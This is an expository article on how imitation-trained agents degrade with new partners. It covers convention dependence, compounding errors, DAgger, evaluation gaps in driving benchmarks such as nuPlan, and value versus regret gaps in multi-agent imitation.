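# Imitation-trained agents with new partners: distribution shift and dependence on conventions

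## Imitating one participant in a recorded interaction

Imitation learning methods train an artificial agent on recordings of someone else doing a task, without a formula for scoring how well it was done. Many of these tasks, like merging into traffic, cooking in a shared kitchen, or playing cards with a partner, have more than one participant. An agent trained to copy one participant will later work with people or machines that are not in the recordings, and its performance will depend on them as well as on its own skill.

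Two people passing in a corridor are about the smallest example of an interaction that depends on a convention. For *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) filmed forty volunteers in a 1.75-metre-wide hospital corridor in Bordeaux. Some walked around a person who stood still, and others met a person coming the other way. Walkers who meet head-on each slow down and have to choose a side. The volunteers slightly preferred the right when the other person stood still, and much more clearly when both were moving. In Japan, pedestrians favour the left. Moussaïd and colleagues interpret the preference as a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, which works because the participants share it. Neither side is better in itself, but each walker does well to take the side that most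 others take. Two walkers who fail to coordinate can block each other repeatedly even when there is room to pass. In *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, Johnson (2019) calls this a reciprocal dance and notes that it is a nuisance for pedestrians but can cause a crash between vehicles, which cannot change course immediately.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to imitate one walker from each pair in the Bordeaux films. The robot will mostly keep right, which in Bordeaux will look like skill at avoiding people.

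### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. In behavioural cloning, an engineer uses supervised learning on demonstrations to fit a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, so that it predicts the demonstrator's action. The resulting agent is called a clone, and the other participant in the recordings is called the recorded partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used behavioural cloning in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. They recorded about 16 two-person games for each kitchen layout, split each recording into two single-player ones, and trained a model to predict which of six actions the player chose.

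In symbols, with $s$ for the situation (the "state"), $a$ for the demonstrator's action and $\mathcal{D}$ for the recorded pairs, the clone's policy $\hat\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu = \arg\max_{\mu} \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \mu(a\mid s).$$

The formula is derived by finding the policy that makes the recordings most probable. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives it for a single agent, and *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for two participants. The probability of a whole recording is the chance of the opening situation multiplied, at every step, by the chances of the demonstrator's action, the partner's action and the move to the next situation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Only the terms for the demonstrator's actions contain $\mu$, so the other terms are constant and can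 be dropped.

Fitting a clone to one participant takes no account of how the partner responds. The best-fitting clone is the same whether the partner would have waited, swerved or crashed if the demonstrator had acted differently.

If there are few enough situations to list, the clone's behaviour can be calculated by counting. The clone takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $N(s,a)/N(s)$, the share of visits to $s$ in which the demonstrator took $a$. For situations that never occur in the data, Freihaut and colleagues let the clone choose uniformly at random. A neural network would instead extrapolate from similar situations, sometimes sensibly, but there is no recorded action to check the result against. A plain clone is also what *CooT* (2025), a paper on agents that adapt to their teammates, calls "partner-agnostic". It chooses its actions in a given situation the same way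 whoever the partner is, unless the designer includes the partner's earlier behaviour in the description of the situation.

Despite these limits, imitation avoids the need to write a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that somebody has to specify. This has proved hard for driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list considerations for such a reward: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Different stakeholders weigh these differently, and Knox and colleagues found no rigorous method for deciding which of two candidate functions serves them better. They examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that most of the reward functions failed basic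 sanity checks. At least 13 of the publications rewarded a heuristic for good driving instead of its outcome. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Imitating recordings avoids having to specify behaviour that is hard to describe, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). But the recordings show only what the demonstrator did with particular partners, not the reasons for it.

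### The partner as part of the environment

The standard model of a repeated interaction is a Markov game. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions for each participant ($\mathcal{A}$ for the agent and $\mathcal{B}$ for the partner), a distribution $d_0$ over initial states and a horizon of $H$ steps. At each step, both participants see the state $s$. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy $\mu(a\mid s)$, and the partner draws $b$ from its policy $\nu(b\mid s)$. The game then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. The agent receives the reward $r_1(s,a,b)$ and the partner receives $r_2(s,a,b)$. The agent's score $J(\mu,\nu)$ is its expected total reward over the $H$ steps.

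In the cooking game used by Carroll and colleagues, the state includes the cooks' positions and the contents of the pots, and the horizon is 400 steps. Both players receive 20 points for every soup that either delivers, so their interests coincide. Chess players have opposed interests, while road users have interests that partly coincide and partly conflict.

Suppose the partner's policy $\nu$ stays fixed. The agent can then average over the partner's actions, and the two-player game turns, as Freihaut and colleagues note, into a single-player problem with the transition probabilities

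$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{b} P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\nu(b\mid s).$$

For the agent, the partner is part of the environment, so a new partner means a different environment even if the physical setting and what counts as a collision stay the same. Suppose two walkers in the corridor pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise collide. If the recorded partner keeps right nine times out of ten, an agent that keeps right gets past with probability $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. With a new partner from a place where people keep left nine times out of ten, the same action succeeds with probability 0.1.

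Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) base their setting on this observation in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*. They describe the other agent by a behavioural parameter, such as a driver's aggressiveness, and hold the reward, physical dynamics and starting situations constant. Changing the parameter alters the next transition, and through it all later states. Carroll and colleagues used the same equivalence for training. They made a cloned model of a human part of the game's dynamics and trained a second agent on the resulting single-player problem.

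A new partner can make a clone perform worse in two ways. In the corridor example, the situation is familiar and only its outcome changes. In a longer interaction, the partner's behaviour also leads to different situations. Some of these are absent from the recordings, so the clone has no example to copy. This change in the situations the clone encounters is called partner distribution shift.

### Dividing up the loss

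Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\mu$ the clone's, $\nu$ the recorded partner's and $\nu'$ a new partner's. The clone's shortfall against the recorded performance splits into two parts:

$$J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu') = \underbrace{\big[J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu)\big]}_{\text{lost with the recorded partner}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\hat\mu,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu')\big]}_{\text{added by changing the partner}}.$$

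Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor always kept right, and the clone does so 98 times in 100. A successful pass scores 1. With the recorded partner, the demonstrator scores 0.9 on average and the clone 0.884, so imperfect copying lowers the score by 0.016. With the left-keeping partner, the clone's score falls by a further 0.768, to 0.116. Better copying would not help, because a perfect copy of the demonstrator would score 0.1 with the new partner, slightly less than the clone.

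The second bracket can be misleading, because a new partner may simply be worse at the task. A slow cook, for example, lowers any teammate's score. In such cases it is fairer to compare the clone with the best response to the new partner, which is the policy that scores highest against that partner's behaviour. In the corridor, the best response to the left-keeper is to keep left, which scores 0.9, so the clone could have avoided nearly all of its loss. Carroll and colleagues approximated the best response in the kitchen by training an agent directly with the model of a human player that served as the test partner. They found a large gap between that agent and a plain clone.

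Three quite different events can put a clone in trouble with its partner, and they fall in different places in the equation.

The recorded partner may react to the clone's mistakes. For example, if a cloned driver drifts towards the next lane, a neighbour who held a steady course in every recording may brake. The neighbour's policy $\nu$ has not changed, but the recordings contain no drifting car. This loss belongs to the first bracket, and it can grow from step to step as one error leads to another, which is known as compounding errors.

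A partner may also choose to depart from recorded play, typically because it gains by doing so. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give the example of a navigation service trained on the route recommendations of its earlier version. If all drivers obey, the new recommendations only need to serve them as well as the old ones did. But a busy driver may ignore a long route, and traffic then reaches states for which there is no record of what the old service recommended. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the value gap from the regret gap. The value gap is how much worse the learned policies score than the demonstrators' when everyone follows them. The regret gap is how much more a participant can gain by deviating from the learned policies than from the demonstrators'.

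Finally, the partner may follow a different convention, as the left-keeping walker does. This partner is neither responding to an error nor trying to exploit anyone. The left-keeper would do as well as people in Bordeaux do if paired with someone who also keeps left.

Real data rarely separate the effect of a new convention from that of other unfamiliar conditions. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) trained a driving clone only on recordings from Las Vegas and tested it in simulation with traffic that reacts to the car. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Unfamiliar streets must account for a good part of that drop, because the clone also fell to 0.32 in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right, as in Las Vegas.

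### Ways to score a clone

In open loop, evaluators show the clone recorded situations and compare its predictions with what the demonstrator did. The corridor clone picks the demonstrator's side in 98 of 100 filmed encounters. In closed loop, evaluators let the clone act and check the outcome, which for the corridor clone is whether it gets past people as it walks down the corridor. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the situations, which is the expert's behaviour in open loop and the policy's own in closed loop.

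Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same systems in opposite order. On nuPlan, a benchmark by Karnchanachari and colleagues with 1,282 hours of human driving, a clone scored 0.90 in open loop, while a simple hand-written rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the rule scored higher, 0.76 to 0.67. That test may have favoured the rule because the simulated traffic ran on a similar one, but the rule also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

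A later comparison by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, supports the same conclusion. Using published results for seven driving systems, it found no significant correlation between distance from the human trajectory and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36). The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. With only seven systems, however, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. An open-loop score based on collisions, progress and staying on the road correlated much more strongly with the driving score (0.90 across eight systems), so the choice of open-loop measure also matters.

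Log replay lies between the two. The agent acts, but the other participants repeat their recorded movements without reacting, so a fixed list of actions replaces $\nu(b\mid s)$. If a robot steps to the wrong side, a replayed pedestrian walks straight into it. Developers still train agents with log replay. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a simulated car for staying near the human driver's recorded path, which would stop being a valid reference if the surrounding traffic began to respond. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests where replay breaks down. Its test cases steer the car away from the recording so that the replayed traffic would hit it or come close, and real road users would have to react.

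Closed-loop tests also require a choice of partner. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play pairs it with separately trained agents. Two copies of the Bordeaux clone get past each other about 96 times in 100, but a Bordeaux clone and a clone trained on the mirror-image habit do so about 4 times in 100. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to record scores for a two-player game. Evaluators train several agents and enter the score of every pairing in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. A large difference between the two averages indicates that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training.

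Good self-play scores can hide poor performance with other partners. The self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues did very well when paired with themselves, but struggled to match even a plain clone when their partner was a model of human play. Clones can also have trouble with each other. Some of the cloned cooks repeatedly walked into each other until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook take a random action.

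A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no participant can gain by changing only its own policy, which makes each policy a best response to the others. In the corridor, everyone keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping left. Much of the theory of imitation with several participants assumes that the recorded demonstrators were playing a Nash equilibrium, including the work of Freihaut and colleagues and its successor, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). Carroll and colleagues do not assume this of their human cooks, who make mistakes and move more slowly than an optimal player would.

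## How small errors grow when the partner reacts to them

In the corridor, imperfect copying lowered the clone's performance with its recorded partner by only 0.016, because each encounter lasted a single step. Over a longer episode, errors can compound at a rate that depends on how the partner responds to them.

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much reward compounding errors can lose in the worst case. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $h$, in the situations the demonstrator reaches at that step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over all $H$ steps, which is the error rate that an open-loop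 test estimates.

Now imagine the clone and the demonstrator starting from the same situation, with the same partner and the same luck. They pass through identical situations until the clone first chooses differently. The probability that this has happened by step $h$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_h$. From then on the clone can lose at most 1 per step. Adding up over the episode gives

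$$J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\varepsilon_k\;\le\;H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\varepsilon_k\;=\;\varepsilon H^2 .$$

One factor of $H$ is the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other is the number of steps that this error can ruin. A program that labels photographs does not have the second factor, because a mistake on one photograph does not change the next photograph.

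The bound assumes the worst about everything that follows an error, including the partner's reaction. Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. If the first error spoils that step and every later one, the expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{h}\right)\approx 37 .$$

If the neighbouring driver instead sees the car drift and leaves it some room, the clone is back in a familiar situation within two steps. It makes about one error per episode and loses two steps each time, so the expected loss is about two steps. The clone is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference of 35 steps out of 100 comes from whether the partner repairs the error or amplifies it.

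If returning to a familiar situation takes twenty steps on average, the clone loses about 14 steps, which is between the losses in the other two versions. The loss also grows with the length of the episode. Over 200 steps, the clone loses 114 steps in the unforgiving version, three times as many as before, and about 4 in the version with the helpful neighbour, twice as many as before.

Nor is the quadratic growth an artefact of loose algebra. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to work from its own previous output, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ items is

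$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 ,$$

which comes to about 29 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$. For small $\varepsilon$ it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon H^2$.

### Recoverability and DAgger

The two neighbours in the example differ in how much damage one wrong action does. Ross and colleagues measure this damage with a recoverability constant, $u$, which is the most that total reward can fall if the clone takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then controls the rest of the episode. The constant is small if the demonstrator can always get back on course within a few steps, but it can be as large as $H$ if one wrong action ruins the episode.

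To bound the clone's loss, start with an episode played entirely by the demonstrator and give the clone control of the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extension changes the score only if the clone and the demonstrator disagree at the newly added step, and then by at most $u$. After $H$ extensions the clone plays the whole episode, so

$$J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu)\le u\,\varepsilon' H .$$

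Here $\varepsilon'$ is the clone's error rate in the situations the clone reaches. It may not be low, because behavioural cloning keeps errors low only in the situations the demonstrator reaches. The constant $u$ also depends on the partner, because the demonstrator has to recover from errors while interacting with that partner. For example, a skilled driver can correct a drift more easily when nearby drivers make room than when they don't.

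Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower $\varepsilon'$. An ordinary clone first acts, and an expert says what it would have done in each situation the clone reached. The engineer adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, so that a poor first clone does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one of the policies loses no more than $u\varepsilon_N H$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations collected. The loss then grows linearly with the horizon if $u$ stays small.

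DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about situations that the expert would not have got into. With a partner in the picture it needs something more. The clone has to make its mistakes in front of somebody, and the new data will show that participant's reactions. A cloned driver that practises among patient drivers learns to recover among patient drivers. (Tang and colleagues adapt the idea of a queryable expert to partners who deviate for their own gain.)

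*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns in simulators that reconstruct real streets. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans from recorded situations, and there they planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. But when all six models had to drive the turns, they passed only 36% on average, even under a looser rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

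Gao and colleagues compared one of these models' errors in recorded situations with its errors in situations it had created. They checked whether the model's plan stayed within a one-metre corridor around the human path. Inside junctions, the plan left the corridor on 2–3% of recorded frames, and on 12% of frames when the model continued from positions it had reached itself. These rates are closely related to $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, and the second is at least four times the first.

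In the same experiments, a car's ability to recover from an error depended heavily on where it was. A car that drifts on a straight road usually steers back, but at a junction a small error in direction can decide whether the turn succeeds. Turning the car by 4° at the entry made the models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while moving it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Gao and colleagues also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's current heading error. This rescued 36 of them, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3.

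They then trained a lane-keeping model that originally passed 19% of turns in one of the simulators. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and a further stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples labelled in situations the model itself had reached, the pass rate dropped by 9 points in that simulator and by 14 and 15 points in two simulators not used for training. Artificial errors were a poor substitute for the model's own. After practice at returning from deliberate pushes off course, the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long, but it passed no more turns on its own.

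Other road users play a small part in these results. In nine out of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, so errors can compound without a partner's involvement. The training also provides little evidence about partners who react. A second paper from the same group, *Lao Siji* by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the teacher behind a closely related model, a program that has access to the map and computes a path back to the route. The teacher never tells the car to slow down, which suits a simulator where the other cars replay their recorded movements instead of reacting. DAgger taught the car to stay on the road, but a separate hand-written speed rule controls its distance from the car ahead. Without that rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 test scenes.

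### When cloning avoids the penalty for long episodes

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behavioural cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that this argument is weaker than it looks for clones trained with the logarithmic loss, the objective used above to define $\hat\mu$.

Let $n$ be the number of recorded episodes, $\Pi$ the set of policies that the learner can choose from, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $\delta$ a small probability that the recordings are unrepresentative. The classical analysis gives a loss of order $RH\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With rewards of up to 1 at each step, $R=H$ and the loss grows with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation,

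$$J(\mu_E)-J(\hat\mu)\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $R=H$ this grows only linearly, without any questions to an expert.

The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode, instead of the error rate per step. The clone loses no reward in episodes without a disagreement and at most $R$ in the others, so its expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The two policies visit the same situations until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever one is acting and can be estimated from the demonstrator's recordings alone. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole episodes, which keeps $\rho$ below a limit that shrinks as $n$ grows and does not depend on $H$.

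The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The worked example keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 at every episode length, and $\rho$ is 63% at 100 steps. Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings. Longer recordings contain more examples of the same rule, so the error rate per step should fall as the horizon grows. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/H$, then $\varepsilon H^2$ grows only as $H$.

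Foster and colleagues also ran experiments, in which clones of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player did no worse, relative to their demonstrators, as episodes got longer. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require. None of these tasks tested cooperation with a partner, and each clone had the same network architecture as its demonstrator.

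The theorem still holds when the partner reacts strongly to errors, provided the recorded partner reacted the same way. Those reactions are part of the transition probabilities $P_\nu$, and the proof already allows an episode with an error to lose all its reward. The guarantee no longer holds when $\nu$ changes, because the recordings bound the chance of a disagreement only in situations that arise with the recorded partner.

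The theorem also requires that $\Pi$ contain the demonstrator's policy. This is doubtful when people respond to cues that the recordings omit. For example, a driver may wait because a pedestrian looked up, but a log of positions does not record the look. A policy given only positions then cannot match the driver everywhere. It may rely on a proxy such as the car's own last action, which is known as the copycat problem. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy in $\Pi$ errs at some rate per step, that part of the loss can again grow with $RH$. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* and argue that a learner that cannot avoid all mistakes must interact with the environment to find out which ones are tolerable.

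The fast result also requires the demonstrator to follow one rule at every step, so that all steps provide examples of it. Two people who adapt to each other during an episode may not follow such a rule, unless the description of the situation includes their shared history. The demonstrator must also always act the same way in the same situation, and human partners vary a good deal. If the demonstrator sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same situation, the error shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with $H^2$ again.

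A clone that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly, so it disagrees at practically every step and $\rho$ is useless as a measure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple-looking tasks with continuous actions, the loss in use can exceed the error on the demonstrator's data by a factor exponential in $H$. A deviation that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove this effect. These are worst cases, and the walking figure shows that not every task with continuous actions is like them. How much errors grow in a given road scene depends partly on how the other drivers respond to small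 deviations.

### Whose errors caused the crashes?

An older driving experiment lets us roughly separate the clone's errors from the effect of its partners. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a clone on 30 minutes of human driving from 200 traffic scenes. At each step, the clone chose one of 651 combinations of steering and acceleration, and in open-loop tests it matched the human's choice 97–99% of the time. An episode in their simulator lasts 80 steps, so if errors were independent, a clone with 98% accuracy would finish an episode without an error only about 20% of the time.

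On 10,000 new scenes, when copies of the clone drove all the cars, it reached its goal in 49% of cases, had a collision rate of 14.1%, and left the road in 15% of cases. When the other cars replayed human recordings, those figures were 44%, 14.4% and 19%.

Changing the partner barely changed the number of collisions, which suggests that unfamiliar partners were not the main problem. By contrast, agents that Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained by plain reinforcement learning in self-play, without holding them close to human data, did depend on their partners. Their collision rate rose from 9% among copies of themselves to 27% among replayed humans.

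The results on the training scenes support the same conclusion. The replayed cars moved exactly as they had in the recordings, yet the clone reached its goal only 52% of the time. Its success depended on which car it drove. All its demonstrations came from the vehicle that had collected the data. When the clone drove that vehicle, it reached the goal 73% of the time, close to the 78% that the human's own actions achieved once rounded to the 651 options. In randomly chosen other cars it reached the goal 51% of the time, because its own place in the scene made the situations unfamiliar.

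This evidence is limited because a copy of the clone makes the clone's mistakes and a replayed car cannot dodge, so neither is much like a person who notices an error and responds. The partners also had some effect, since the goal rate fell by five points with replayed traffic. But the clone still failed often among cars that moved exactly as recorded, so many of its failures do not depend on partners reacting to it.

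Later planners are far better, but open-loop accuracy still does not identify the best of them. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several imitation planners repeatedly on the nuPlan driving data, changing only the random seed. The planners with the best open-loop accuracy were often not the best in closed loop, and runs with almost identical open-loop losses differed substantially in closed-loop performance. Open-loop scores improved steadily during training while closed-loop scores fluctuated, often peaking early.

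Li and colleagues used this variation by alternating between two such models during a drive. This improved all the planners they evaluated, and switching at every step worked best. A plausible reason is that the two models make different errors, so each interrupts the other's drift, as one would expect if accumulated error is the problem.

Open-loop loss is still informative. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the driverless-car company, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together along a power law as models in one family got larger. The relationship did not hold between families. Some of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results comes from caution rather than compounding errors. Of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared on safety-based scores, the one with the fewest predicted collisions ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop,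 where it lost points for driving too slowly.

### Traffic that answers back

The nuPlan simulator allows a more direct test of reactions because it can run the same scene with replayed or reactive traffic. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, the reactive cars start with their recorded position and speed, then follow the lane centre using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from the gap to the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react.

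Imitation planners score lower when the surrounding traffic reacts to them. *MDG* (2025) reports that Diffusion-Planner, a strong imitator, scored 89.87 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 82.80 with IDM traffic, which reacts. PDM-Closed, which proposes paths along the lane, simulates them and picks the best by rule, scored 92.84 and 92.12. *CaRL* (2025) attributes the imitators' difficulty to training with cars that never reacted. Its own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, lost less than a point.

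Real drivers do not obey IDM, however, and an imitator might be losing points for expecting normal human behaviour. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), Peng, Yao and colleagues therefore replaced the rule-based cars with a model trained on recorded traffic. It lets cars edge around an obstacle or yield at a junction, which IDM cars do not do. They then scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic. These are the results on the hard test set:

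| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | replay | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.05 |
| IDM | rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and learning | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.63 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 42.80 | 46.13 | +3.33 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 49.06 | 55.71 | +6.65 |
| RasterModel | learned | 52.44 | 51.12 | −1.32 |
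| PlanTF | learned | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.07 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.87 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion-Planner by six points in one kind of traffic and loses by eight in the other. On a random selection of scenes, the gap narrows but the order holds, with PDM-Closed ahead by 90.62 to 88.46 in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from simplistic traffic and that their own benchmark is fairer.

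The learned traffic may also favour imitation-trained planners. A planner and a traffic model that both learned from human records will tend to predict the same manoeuvres. This seems to matter, because in the first row of the table a replayed human drive gains 17 points, more than any planner, even though it cannot respond to anything. The learned traffic must therefore leave the original drive largely undisturbed. This is partly because only the cars most involved with the test car use the learned model, while the rest replay their recordings. Such traffic keeps a scene close to the recording, which is where imitation-trained planners perform best. Diffusion-Planner may have a further advantage because the traffic model uses the same kind of neural network.

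Learning from records did not help every planner, though, and RasterModel's score fell by a point. It is reasonable for a test to reward familiarity with human driving if the planner will meet humans. Peng and colleagues found that the learned cars matched the recorded distribution of time to collision much more closely than IDM cars did. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. IDM traffic may also favour PDM-Closed, which uses the same formula.

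The learned traffic is therefore probably the better guide to how a planner would perform among drivers like those in the recordings. It is a weak test of new partners because its simulated drivers come from the same source as the planner's training data. Testing on the same streets with a traffic model trained on drivers from another city would show how much of Diffusion-Planner's lead depends on the similarity between the two.

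## Why perfect imitation can fail when a partner departs from recorded play

An imitation-trained agent could match its demonstrator in every situation that arises with the recorded partner and still fail with a new partner, because the new partner may create situations that the recordings do not contain.

### A junction where the recorded partner always yields

Two cars approach a junction. The partner either yields or keeps going, and the other driver sees this and then drives on or brakes. If neither gives way, they crash and each scores −10. Every other outcome scores 0, because the delay from waiting is too small to count.

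The demonstrator drives on when the partner yields and would brake if the partner did not. But the recorded partner always yields, so every recording shows the demonstrator driving on. A clone trained by counting the demonstrator's actions in each situation copies this perfectly. It has no examples of a partner who does not yield, so when it meets one, it chooses at random between braking and driving on.

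Now a new partner arrives who fails to yield in 20% of encounters. The clone's expected loss is

$$0.2\times 0.5\times 10 = 1$$

per encounter. The demonstrator would have lost nothing with the same partner. A neural network might do worse than the random choice, because driving on is the only action in its data. If it always drove on, it would lose 2 per encounter.

More recordings of the same partner would not help, since a million of them contain no more information about braking than ten do. Tests with the recorded partner would not reveal the problem either, because the clone makes no errors in open loop and never crashes in closed loop.

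The left-keeping walker in the corridor also defeated a perfect copy, but there the demonstrator would have failed too. To separate the two cases, compare the clone with the demonstrator while both face the new partner $\nu'$:

$$J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\hat\mu,\nu')=\underbrace{\big[J(\mu_E,\nu)-J(\mu_E,\nu')\big]}_{\text{the demonstrator would lose this too}}+\underbrace{\big[J(\mu_E,\nu')-J(\hat\mu,\nu')\big]}_{\text{only the clone loses this}}.$$

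For a perfect copy in the corridor, the demonstrator's share is 0.8 and the clone's is 0. At the junction, the demonstrator's share is 0 and the clone's is 1. The clone's share depends on what the demonstrator would have done in situations that never came up.

### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang and colleagues analyse this problem for a mediator, such as the navigation service described earlier, which privately recommends an action to each participant at every step. The mediator learns its policy $\sigma$ from recordings of an expert mediator with policy $\sigma_E$. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be participant $i$'s expected total reward when everyone obeys. A deviation $\phi$ is a rule by which one participant replaces the recommended actions with others, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ is participant $i$'s reward when $i$ follows this rule and everyone else obeys. The value gap is

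$$\max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The regret of a mediator is the most that any participant can gain by disobeying,

$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_\phi\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

and the regret gap is $\mathcal R(\sigma)-\mathcal R(\sigma_E)$.

With only one participant, the regret gap equals the value gap. Disobeying the mediator then means choosing another policy, and the best available score $J^*$ is the same under either mediator. $J^*$ therefore cancels in the regret gap, $[J^*-J(\sigma)]-[J^*-J(\sigma_E)]$, which leaves the value gap, $J(\sigma_E)-J(\sigma)$. With more participants, the gain from disobeying also depends on how the mediator tells the others to respond, so the two gaps can differ.

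Tang and colleagues locate the difference by splitting participant $i$'s gain from a deviation into three terms:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)=\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{\text{difference under deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain against the expert}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{ordinary value gap}}.$$

Good imitation makes the ordinary value gap small. The gain against the expert does not depend on the imitation, and it is never positive if the expert's recommendations form an equilibrium. The remaining term, the difference under deviation, compares the two mediators when the participant disobeys both in the same way. This term can still be large because disobedience leads to new situations, and the recordings do not show what the expert would have recommended there.

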